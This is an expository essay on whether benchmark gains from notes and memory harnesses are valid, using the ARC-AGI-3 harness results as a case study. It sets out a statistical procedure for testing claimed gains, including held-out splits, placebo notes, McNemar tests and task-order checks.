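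The argument for narrow notes depends on the work really repeating, and the invented rule about long arguments shows how much repetition it takes. That rule gained ten points on the collection it came from and lost twenty on the other one. If a share s of future arguments resembles the first collection and the rest resembles the second, the average effect is

10s − 20(1 − s) points,

which is positive only when s is above two thirds. A team that keeps such a rule is betting on where its next items will come from, and it needs some way of noticing when that changes.

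## Does a gain from notes make a benchmark result invalid?

Whether a benchmark score is valid depends on what someone concludes from it. On the invented test of a hundred arguments, the rule that long arguments are usually invalid raised the solver's score from 70 to 80. The solver did get ten more answers right, and anyone who needs those arguments sorted is better off with the rule. But the gain doesn't show that the solver has become better at judging arguments.

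Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because they also test things that nobody can observe directly, which they call constructs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the capabilities of language models. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the thing under test, so the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. For example, they judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they are less comfortable when people treat the result as evidence of "logical reasoning". Only 53.4% of the 445 benchmark papers they reviewed gave any evidence of construct validity.

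### Four claims that a gain might support

If notes raise a solver's score on held-out items from the dataset they were written for, the gain can still come from regularities in that dataset. People draw at least four conclusions from such a gain.

A gain from notes does not show that the model knows the task. That conclusion requires that the extra right answers come from task knowledge, and that this knowledge was in the weights before the model began writing. The gain supports neither premise. GPT-4.1's list of film titles came from labelled items, so it reflects those items rather than what GPT-4.1 knew. Even when the knowledge clearly came from the model, "knows" can be the wrong word. GPT-4o could write a program that solves the Game of 24, but it seldom did so without notes. Reporting the scores with and without notes is clearer than arguing about whether GPT-4o knew how to play.

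A more modest claim is that the model performs the task with these notes. This claim is about the model and notes together, so it doesn't matter who wrote the notes or whether the writer saw labels for other items. It does assume that people will use the same notes with the same model and settings, and that future items will resemble the test items. A gain on held-out items is strong evidence that the claim holds for more items from the same source, but it doesn't show that future items will come from that source.

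Some researchers want to show that the model can learn from experience. That is a claim about the procedure that produced the notes. It requires that the lessons come from the model's own attempts, that the lessons cause the gain rather than a longer prompt or extra computation, and that the procedure work again on another occasion. A gain on one dataset does not establish any of these. The third is the easiest to overlook, because a test with a thousand items can measure the effect of one page of notes very precisely but is still a single trial of the procedure. One procedure produced three playbooks for Qwen3.8-27B on AppWorld, and only the first beat the score without notes, so a developer who stopped after that one would have reported successful learning.

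The most ambitious conclusion is that the model will do well on other work. This requires the new work to call on the same abilities as the benchmark. It also requires either that the notes hold outside the dataset or that the model can write equally good ones for the new work. A gain on the original dataset supports none of these conditions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes a relevant check from measurement theory. Scores on several benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should agree with one another to some degree (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should separate mathematical reasoning from other abilities (discriminant validity). If notes raise the score on one mathematics benchmark and leave the others unchanged, that score has become a worse guide to mathematical reasoning.

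### Held-out data must match the claim

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, proposed a rule for how far a test should reach. The more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out data should differ from the data its developers had. They distinguished four levels of generality and checked 17 agent benchmarks against them:

| What the benchmark is for | What it should hold out | Benchmarks that do |
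|---|---|---|
| One task with one kind of data, such as US grade-school maths problems | New items of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights on a site that may change its layout | Items from a different distribution | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in many domains | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

A benchmark passed even if its designers had only said that they would add a suitable held-out set. Seven of the 17 had no held-out set and no announced plan for one. The rule applies equally well to notes, even though the agents of 2024 are long obsolete.

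Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. The leading agent at the time, STeP, completed 35.8% of them, more than double the score of the best agent in the original WebArena paper. STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's tasks. To open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for example, the agent added "/user/" and the username to the current address, which would stop working if the site changed its address format. Kapoor and colleagues don't fault the developers, who had set out to build procedures for tasks they knew in advance. They worry that someone choosing a web agent from the leaderboard would take STeP's score, which is good evidence of how it performs WebArena's tasks, as evidence of how it would perform other tasks.

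### Should a score with notes count?

A common defence of notes is that people use them too. This comparison only supports notes under declared rules, which may be less than the defenders want. Accountants aren't thought less competent for looking up a tax rate, so it seems odd to test a model with nothing to consult. But examiners tell candidates what they may bring, and they don't rank open-book marks against closed-book ones. Bringing a copy of the answer key to an exam is also different from looking up a tax rate.

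A stronger defence is that the notes are part of the product. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can keep notes in the coding tool Codex when its context window fills up, and it can search earlier windows. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default. A test that removes such notes measures a system that few customers will use. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish model evaluation, which helps researchers learn which changes improve a model, from downstream evaluation, which helps a buyer choose a system. For the buyer, this defence seems right to me, though limited.

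Codex comes with the ability to take notes, but it doesn't come with notes about a particular benchmark. A score that depends on such notes doesn't measure the performance of the product people can buy.

Withholding notes can also make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model could remember more of its own work. Underestimates matter most in tests for dangerous abilities, because a user who wants such an ability will look for the prompt that brings it out. In those tests, a score should count even if the model used notes by a human expert, as long as a determined user could get hold of them. However, a score with the best available notes estimates what the model can be brought to do, not what it does for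 an ordinary user, and it estimates neither if the notes contain the test's answers.

The most practical objection to notes is that they make models harder to compare. If one model scores 90% with a cheat sheet and another scores 87% without one, the scores don't show which model is better. Giving both models the same notes may not make the comparison fair, because the same page can help one model and badly hurt another. One algebra sheet, for example, made Llama answer "false" to every problem. If each developer writes notes for its own model instead, the result depends partly on how hard each developer tried. Since neither arrangement is neutral, evaluators have to describe the one they used when they publish a score.

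Labels in a model's notes invalidate a benchmark result if they belong to the test items, but not if they come from separate training items. Developers routinely train models on labelled examples, and people still accept the resulting scores as valid. Labels from training items do undermine the claim that the model already knew the task, and they weaken the claim that it learned from its own experience. They don't affect the claim that it performs the task with these notes.

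Finally, the gain may disappear on other datasets. This is equally true of gains from ordinary training, and it doesn't matter to a team with only one codebase. But readers usually use a benchmark score to choose a model for their own work. A developer who knows that a gain is limited to one dataset and publishes it without saying so will mislead them, even if every figure is correct.

The argument for counting a gain from notes is stronger than the argument against it when the claim is about a system and the notes are reported as part of that system. It fails when the claim is about the model alone.

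### A benchmark that tests learning itself

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning itself, whereas in most benchmarks notes are an aid to some other ability. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

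A model with no record of earlier moves in its context would face every move as if it were the first, so it could not show that it had learned anything. Banning all notes would therefore make this benchmark's result less valid.

The score compares the model's number of actions with a baseline from human players who were also seeing the game for the first time. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²,

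with a cap for levels where the model is much more efficient than people. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and an unfinished level scores zero. A game's score is a weighted average of its levels, in which later levels count for more. Forgetting can therefore cost a model points by wasting its actions or by preventing it from finishing.

The best model scored 0.50% when the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by early September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes the game's screens to the model and the model's moves back to the game. Both scores are for 55 unpublished games, which ARC Prize calls semi-private because it has to send them to outside companies' models.

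The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. It carries the model's visible replies over to later moves, but not its hidden reasoning, the private working it produces before each reply, so the model has to decide what to write down. Astra's notes were terse and precise. One listed the screen coordinates of a game's controls, and another gave the order in which to lengthen and shorten several coloured mechanisms.

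The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary so that the model can continue. By contrast, OpenAI found in July that the official harness at the time dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

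ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies. The table shows the scores in per cent and the differences in percentage points.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
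| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

### What the difference measures

The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses the best of six scores from each column, and those two scores come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the difference ranges from 36 to 81 points. ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run, so the small differences within the adapter column probably mean little.

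None of these differences is a gain from notes, because Astra wrote notes in the Standard harness too, and ARC Prize reports no run without them. The table compares a harness that keeps only what Astra chose to write down with one that also keeps its hidden reasoning and a summary of older material. Because both features change at once, these runs don't show how much each contributed. The bottom row is hard to explain by preserved reasoning alone. With effort set to "none", there should be little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still adds 61.5 points. Unless Astra reasons privately even at that setting, compaction or some other difference between the harnesses must account for most of the rise.

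Much of the Standard harness's shortfall seems to come from games that Astra never finished. Astra scored so high with the adapter that it must have finished nearly all of its 330 semi-private runs there (55 games at six effort levels). But ARC Prize counts only 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, and that count includes the public games. Astra therefore finished at most a little over half of the semi-private runs in the Standard harness.

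Astra's 99.9% depends on both the model and the harness, and there is no single correct way to divide the score between them. The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore overstates the harness's role. With the same two kinds of memory, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%, although it played the public games, which are not the ones in Astra's test. Astra also scored 62.7% without the adapter, compared with 7.8% for Sol in the official harness.

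Which score better measures learning depends on whether deciding what to remember is part of that ability. ARC Prize names four components of what the benchmark tests: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Memory isn't on that list, but Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the organisers now include it among the skills the benchmark requires. If good note-taking is part of learning a game, the Standard harness tests it, and the adapter does some of it for the model. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

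If memory is only a piece of equipment, the Standard harness imposes a handicap that no human player had, since people don't lose their train of thought after every move. ARC Prize makes a similar comparison with human conditions when it discusses a third set-up, in which Astra could write and run code. It attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. By the same reasoning, the adapter is the fairer set-up for comparing Astra with people, at least in what it lets the player remember. With the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels.

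### How ARC Prize reports the two results

In spring 2026, ARC Prize's position was that the official leaderboard would use no special harness, only one short prompt for all models. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives good reasons for caution. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, in effect an answer sheet. It also hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried these on the rest. With such a harness, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

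OpenAI's July result was harder to dismiss, because the two settings were general features of its products. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every API user can switch on, as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported. He concedes that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue". ARC Prize now says the two harnesses measure different things, and it publishes both results with labels.

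The labels matter because the figures are easy to mix up. OpenAI's launch table lists Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, but OpenAI discloses only in a footnote that Astra ran in a different harness. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is 69.7 points in that table and 32.5 points with Astra's standard score. The second comparison may also be uneven, because The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features the Claude interface already had.

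By December, the choice of harness also affected which model came first. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. With an adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%, which shrinks the gap between them from 20.5 points to 2.5. The Standard results are the relevant ones for judging which model takes the best notes for itself, while the adapter results are relevant to choosing a product with its memory features switched on.

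Both harnesses provide evidence that a model can learn from experience, but only within one game. ARC Prize designs each game to differ from the others, so a high score doesn't show that notes from one job would help with the next. A developer could also have trained its model on many similar games, and neither harness rules this out, because the weights are the same in both.

Other tests are needed to show how well Astra does other kinds of work, and its results on them are uneven. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 42.2 points on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing, but by only 1.4 points on the programming test DeepSWE. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* places Astra first on Epoch AI's overall index of capabilities but behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a milestone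 but not proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real work lacks.

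## How should an evaluator test a claimed gain?

A gain from notes has several possible causes, and an evaluator can test for most of them with the solver, some spare items and a few altered versions of the notes. The order of the steps matters because an evaluator can't hide test items from a writer that has already seen them. This procedure is for offline notes on a task with definite right answers, and online notes need extra steps.

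### Divide the items into three sets

Before anyone writes notes, the evaluator divides the labelled items into three sets with no items in common:

- The writing set is for the writer, which sees the items and their labels.
- The selection set (often called the validation set) is for choosing among versions of the notes.
- The test set is for measuring the gain, after the developer has stopped changing the notes.

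In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) used a split like this to study prompt optimisation, with GPT-5 rewriting the prompts of two smaller models. In the 17 runs that ended with a changed prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the selection set and 5.2 on the test set. The difference can be much larger in a single run. On questions about hearsay, the legal rule against second-hand testimony, GPT-4.1 Mini's selection score rose from 76% to 96%, while its test score rose from 35 to 36 correct answers out of 49. In a separate check, they let the optimiser see the test questions. Accuracy on those questions rose from 69% to 95%, compared with 73% when they stayed hidden.

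An evaluator should put items from the same document or template in the same set, as Lumer and colleagues did. Otherwise, the writer will in effect see part of the test.

Choosing among versions on a separate selection set keeps the luck of that choice out of the final test result. If a developer has too few items for a selection set and scores every version on the test, the best version's gain has to exceed what the best of the same number of useless versions would show by chance. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) estimates that chance gain by resampling the test results. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, the best of 36 prompts gained 0.019 on the paper's accuracy measure, less than the roughly 0.027 expected by chance. On MultiNLI, the best gain was 2.7 times the gain expected by chance.

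### Run the baseline twice

A solver can give different answers to the same question on different occasions, so the next step is to run it twice without notes and count the items that change between right and wrong. In Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, 9 of 48 coding tasks changed in this way, almost one in five. If q is the share of items that change and n is the number of items, the smallest gain that a test has a good chance of detecting is roughly

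2.8 × √(q / n).

(The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level.) For Renor's 48 tasks, this comes to about 18 points. This is optimistic because adding notes usually changes more answers than a simple repeat does.

Renor tested an automatic reminder that puts a small coding agent's last finding back into its context after the conversation is trimmed. On the first 48 tasks, the agent solved 29 with the reminder and 25 without it, a gain of 8.3 percentage points. On 50 new tasks, it solved 18 with the reminder and 23 without it. Across both batches, it solved 47 with the reminder and 48 without it. An evaluator who had stopped after the first batch could easily have reported a benefit. Renor had set the analysis rules in advance, which made it harder to present the better batch as the main result.

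Results can be much more stable on tasks that a model completes in a single response. When Mitra and Mahmud repeated an instruction-following test with an unchanged prompt, only 1 of 42 results changed.

An evaluator should also run a short trial to confirm that the notes reach the solver. In Renor's trial runs, the agent never wrote the notes it was supposed to write, so the memory condition would have contained no notes. In *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, İşcan (2026) found that one way of running a small model silently cut prompts off at 2,048 tokens, although the instructions being tested were almost 4,900 tokens long.

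### Compare the notes with five alternatives

The evaluator then runs the same solver on the same test items with different material in the prompt. Each comparison tests a different explanation for the gain.

| Material in the prompt | What it means if the solver does as well as with the notes |
|---|---|
| No notes | The notes have no measurable benefit |
| Placebo notes | Any longer or more orderly prompt would have done the same |
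| Notes written from shuffled labels | The writer learned nothing useful from which answer goes with which item |
| The raw examples | Turning the examples into notes only made the prompt shorter |
| Expert-written notes | The notes are about as useful as an expert's, or the solver can't benefit from either |

**Placebo notes.** İşcan instructed models to treat their programs as scientific conjectures and try to refute them. The placebo was a text of the same length with ordinary advice on good coding practice. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small model, attempted 164 programming problems eight times each, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed. The model solved 57 problems without instructions, 93 with the full instructions and 89 with the placebo. Without the placebo test, the gain of 36 problems would have been attributed to the scientific method, but the placebo produced a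 gain of 32. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, which already solved 95% of the problems, the placebo scored slightly higher than the full instructions.

A good placebo is hard to write. Advice like "check the edge cases" can help with almost any program, so İşcan's placebo probably had some useful content. Comparing the specific instructions with generic advice is therefore a stricter test than comparing them with meaningless text. An evaluator can also use notes about a different task as a placebo. In a later experiment on repairing failed programs, *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) gave a small model real information about its errors, a version with the facts removed, or facts about errors in a different task. Mismatched facts look like real notes but could mislead the model, which makes them easier to beat. İşcan therefore credits the content only if the real version beats the baseline and every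 placebo by margins set in advance. The real version did not meet this standard. On 40 difficult tasks, the model solved 10 with the real error information and 12 with the version that had the facts removed.

Even irrelevant text changes some answers. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's answers to questions with and without a stored web page in its context. Pages paired with random questions turned 11.8% of wrong answers right and 14.5% of right answers wrong. A few of those pages did contain the answer, so irrelevant text did not cause all of these changes.

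A placebo can also match useful notes because the notes contain mistakes. In *Relevant or Random*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to make up examples before solving each problem. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, it scored 71.5% with relevant examples and 75.3% with biology questions. On five reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, relevant examples did slightly better, at 63.2% against 61.7%. The relevant mathematics examples were harder, and GPT-3.5 had solved only 62% of a sample of them correctly, compared with 86% of random mathematics problems. Relevance did help once the examples were right. When Qin and colleagues replaced the answers with GPT-4's and presented the examples as given text, the score on the harder MATH problems rose from 37.0% to 44.4% with relevant examples, but only from 39.2% to 40.0% with random mathematics problems.

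Qin and colleagues didn't test a condition without examples, so their results don't show whether either relevant or irrelevant examples helped. Gwak and colleagues later tested one and found that ready-made examples were barely better than none on GSM8K. The two kinds may therefore have tied partly because neither helped much once the model had finished writing the examples.

**Shuffled labels.** The evaluator randomly reassigns the writing set's labels among its items and has the writer produce new notes by the same procedure. The idea comes from work on examples in prompts, where *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that replacing the examples' labels with random ones barely reduced accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples helped mainly by showing the format, the possible answers and the kind of text to expect.

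Melcer and colleagues found that prompts a model writes from wrong answers can also do about as well as prompts it writes from right ones. But leaving the answers out lowered scores on the liar puzzles, perhaps because even a wrong answer can show the prompt-writing model that the solver answers "unknown" too often.

Shuffling the labels doesn't change how often each one appears. If two thirds of the answers are "invalid", notes written from shuffled labels can still include the advice to answer "invalid" when in doubt. The comparison therefore can't detect a gain from such advice, and the evaluator needs to measure recall for each class to find it.

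**Raw examples.** In the experiment that produced the film list, many-shot prompting beat the cheat sheet by one point but was about twenty times as long. Yang and colleagues compared web pages stored unchanged, as summaries and as structured records. The model that wrote the summaries and records didn't know the later questions. Raw pages helped most, even when the total length of the context was the same. This makes sense for factual questions, since a summariser can't know which fact somebody will ask for. But according to *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), records kept close to an agent's original runs include failed attempts and irrelevant exploration, which can distract an agent or use up its time.

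Testing expert-written notes as well shows how much good notes could have helped. In the first version of *SkillsBench*, curated skills helped and self-written ones didn't, so the agents could use good notes but didn't write them. The baseline for this comparison is easy to get wrong. Li and colleagues report an average of 24.3% without skills over seven agents, but their self-written average of 21.0% covers only five. Subtracting one from the other gives a change of −3.3 points, while using the baseline for the same five agents gives the correct change of −1.3.

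### Keep the budgets equal

A solver with notes reads more text, and it may also write more or make more attempts. To show that the content of the notes causes a gain, the evaluator has to give the alternatives the same resources. Placebo notes control for input length. If notes make the solver reason for twice as long, a fair comparison is with a solver that has no notes but uses the extra tokens in another way, such as answering twice and choosing between its answers. İşcan withdrew an apparent six-point gain for a method of allocating attempts because it disappeared when both sides had the same number of attempts.

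Giving every condition the same output limit can distort the result if the limit is too low. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, capped every response at 200 tokens. The optimised prompts led the model to reason before answering, and the cap cut off 13.9% to 47.0% of responses, depending on the optimiser, before they reached an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, these failures disappeared and accuracy rose further. It is better to set a generous limit and report how many tokens each condition used.

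Notes also take up space that an agent may need. Renor's reminder and its instructions added about 2,000 tokens to every request, and on one set of 16 tasks the software had to trim the conversation 45 times instead of 23. This is a drawback of the reminder itself, so an evaluator should count it rather than correct for it.

### A worked example

Suppose a solver answers 200 test items with and without notes. With the notes, it correctly answers 30 items that it got wrong without them, but misses 14 that it got right without them. The net gain is 16 items, or 8 percentage points.

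McNemar's test asks how easily chance could produce such an imbalance. It ignores the 156 items on which the result stayed the same. If the notes made no difference overall, each of the other 44 would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like the toss of a coin. With b items fixed and c broken, where b is larger,

p = 2 × (probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses).

For at least 30 heads in 44 tosses, p is about 0.02. By the usual standard this is a significant gain.

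With placebo notes, the solver fixes 24 items and breaks 12, a gain of 6 points with a p-value of about 0.07. The real notes gain 2 points more than the placebo, or four items, and only those 2 points can be credited to their content. Although only the result for the real notes is below 0.05, this doesn't show that they work and the placebo doesn't, because neither test compares the two.

Those 2 points are also very uncertain. Suppose the solver's results with notes and with the placebo differ on 40 of the 200 items, so that 22 are right only with the notes and 18 only with the placebo. Using b and c for these two numbers and n for all the items, the approximate 95% interval for the difference is

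(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

This gives 2 ± 6 points. The content might account for the whole gain of 8 points, or it might make the solver score 4 points lower than it does with the placebo. The evaluator would need about 3,900 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points at this rate of disagreement. With only 200, the evaluator can conclude that the prompt with notes scores higher than the bare prompt, but not whether the advice in the notes matters.

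Reading the 14 broken items is often the quickest way to find a bad rule. Many items can also change even when the net score barely moves. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's hearsay tests, a new prompt fixed 8 of 49 items and broke 9, so the score fell by only one item.

### Look inside the notes

If the notes beat the placebo, the next question is which parts of them help and whether those parts hold outside the dataset.

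**An evaluator should search the notes for test answers.** Mitra and Mahmud searched 19 final prompts for any run of eight words that also appeared in the benchmark. Sixteen had none, and the other three had only a stock phrase or an answer template. Li and colleagues don't allow skills in *SkillsBench* to contain task-specific file names, exact solution commands or values taken from the task description, and an automated reviewer checks for them. A text search will miss a paraphrase or a coded list of answers, so the evaluator can also reword the test items and change their order, names and irrelevant details, without changing the answers. If the score with notes falls and the baseline doesn't, the gain probably depends on the model recognising particular items.

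**An evaluator should delete rules one at a time and also test each rule alone.** Melcer and colleagues did both with the parts of their prompt for liar puzzles. Testing each rule alone is useful because, if two rules give the same advice, deleting either one changes nothing, even though that advice may be responsible for the whole gain. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, deleting a skill also shortens the prompt, so it is safer to replace a deleted rule with neutral text of the same length. With many rules, one or two will look important by luck, so the evaluator should confirm them on other items.

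If a rule is precise enough, an evaluator can run it as a program, without a language model. In the invented test of arguments, a program that calls every long argument invalid and every short one valid scores 80%, the same as the solver with that rule, so the solver's own judgement isn't needed to explain the score. But a good score for the program doesn't prove that the rule is superficial, since a program that uses a truth table to check every combination of true and false would score 100%. On the second collection, the length rule scores 50% and the truth table still scores 100%.

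**The evaluator can use a shifted or newly generated test set** that breaks the suspected pattern and leaves the rest of the task alone. For the invented arguments, a program could generate thousands of items, work out the right answers by truth table, and make half of the items at each length valid. For other tasks, somebody who hasn't seen the notes can write new items. The solver also has to take the new test without notes, because the new items may be easier or harder than the old ones. If a program can check proofs of the answers, as in the second stage of the algebra contest, the evaluator can also require a proof so that lucky guesses get no credit.

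### Notes that change during the test

An evaluator who tests online notes is also testing the order of the tasks. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested two methods in which web-browsing agents take notes as they work through a benchmark. One method, ReasoningBank, raised the success rate by 1.5 points in WebArena's usual task order but lowered it by 4.5 points when the researchers shuffled the tasks.

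The usual task order happens to run roughly from easy to hard. Without notes, the agent passed about 75% of the early tasks and less than 40% of those after number 150. An agent that starts with easy tasks probably collects sound lessons before it needs them, but real users won't sort their requests this way. Even the 1.5-point gain was within the variation between runs (p = 0.23).

Other systems' results also depend on task order, though not always enough to turn a gain into a loss. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) reports success rates from 57.5% to 63.8% over four random orders of the same 600 household tasks. A comparison agent scored 56.2% in the original order, so the apparent gain could be from about 1 to 8 points. In *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026), the standard deviation due to task order was 1.8 points, compared with 1.1 for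 randomness in the model's answers. Offline notes can have the same problem if the writer goes through the writing set one item at a time. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) shows that the final quality of notes from a version of Dynamic Cheatsheet varied with the order of the training tasks.

The evaluator should therefore run the test in several random orders. McNemar's test isn't suitable for these results because it treats items as independent, and here an early mistake can affect every later answer. The evaluator has to count each complete run as one observation.

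The evaluator can also find near-duplicates by removing names and numbers from the items and comparing the remaining words, then keep one item from each group. Similar items that aren't duplicates also raise scores when they appear next to each other. In *LifeMem* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored 44.1 when similar tasks were grouped together and 39.6 when they came in random order. If a benchmark lists its items by topic, shuffling them removes this advantage.

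### Write the notes several times

One page of notes comes from a single run of the note-writing procedure, so the evaluator also has to repeat that procedure from the beginning several times and test the notes from each run.

Suppose three sets of notes bring gains of 8, 3 and −2 points. The average is 3 points, but the 95% interval is about ±12, because three results give only a rough estimate of how much the gain varies from set to set. With ten sets and the same spread, the interval shrinks to less than ±4. More test items would make each gain more precise, but they wouldn't reduce the real differences between the sets.

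The result should also include the cost of writing the notes. Yang and colleagues keep a ledger for each stored memory that includes the cost of failed attempts to write it. If notes cost W to write and the solver uses them on n items, writing them adds W/n to the cost of each answer, on top of the cost of reading them. Notes that cost $4 to write add two cents per answer over 200 items and 0.02 cents over 20,000.

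### What to report, and what a small team can afford

A report of a gain from notes should include:

- the size of the three sets, how the evaluator divided the items, and how many versions of the notes anyone scored
- the full text of the notes, what the writer saw, and the models, settings and output limit
- the baseline from both runs, and the scores with notes, placebo notes and any other alternatives
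- the numbers of items fixed and broken, and the difference between notes and placebo with its interval
- class recalls with and without the notes
- the gain from every independently written set of notes
- the gain on a shifted or newly generated test set
- for online notes, the score in each order, the feedback the writer received and the treatment of near-duplicates
- the cost of writing the notes, and the tokens per answer in each condition

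Most of these tests are cheap when the model answers each question in one response. Melcer and colleagues give prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for the model they used. At those prices, 200 answers of 1,000 tokens each, with 2,000 tokens of notes in each prompt, cost about $4. Two baseline runs and the five other conditions cost about $50 in total, more than half of it for the raw examples if they take up 42,000 tokens per prompt. Deleting ten rules one at a time adds about $40, and testing four more sets of notes adds less than $20.

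Writing the notes needn't cost much more. Mitra and Mahmud logged costs of $0.21 to $4.80 for each combination of benchmark and solver. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports 141 optimisation runs and 24 baseline tests for around $800, or about $5 each. Costs rise quickly with many repetitions, and the experiments by Melcer and colleagues would have cost about $42,500 at list prices.

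Agents are more expensive to test. In the first version of *SkillsBench*, one attempt at a task cost $0.55 with Gemini 3 Flash and $0.98 with Gemini 3 Pro. At those prices, five attempts at each of 84 tasks in six conditions would cost about $1,400 to $2,500. A small team could leave out the shuffled labels and raw examples and keep the second baseline run, the placebo and at least three sets of notes.

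Class recalls, text searches and counts of fixed and broken items take very little work, because they use results the team already has. Expert-written notes and a hand-made shifted test set are the hardest to produce, since they take days of skilled work. If the team has time for only one of these two, the shifted set is usually the better choice, because it tests whether the existing notes work on other data, while expert notes show only how much better the notes could be.
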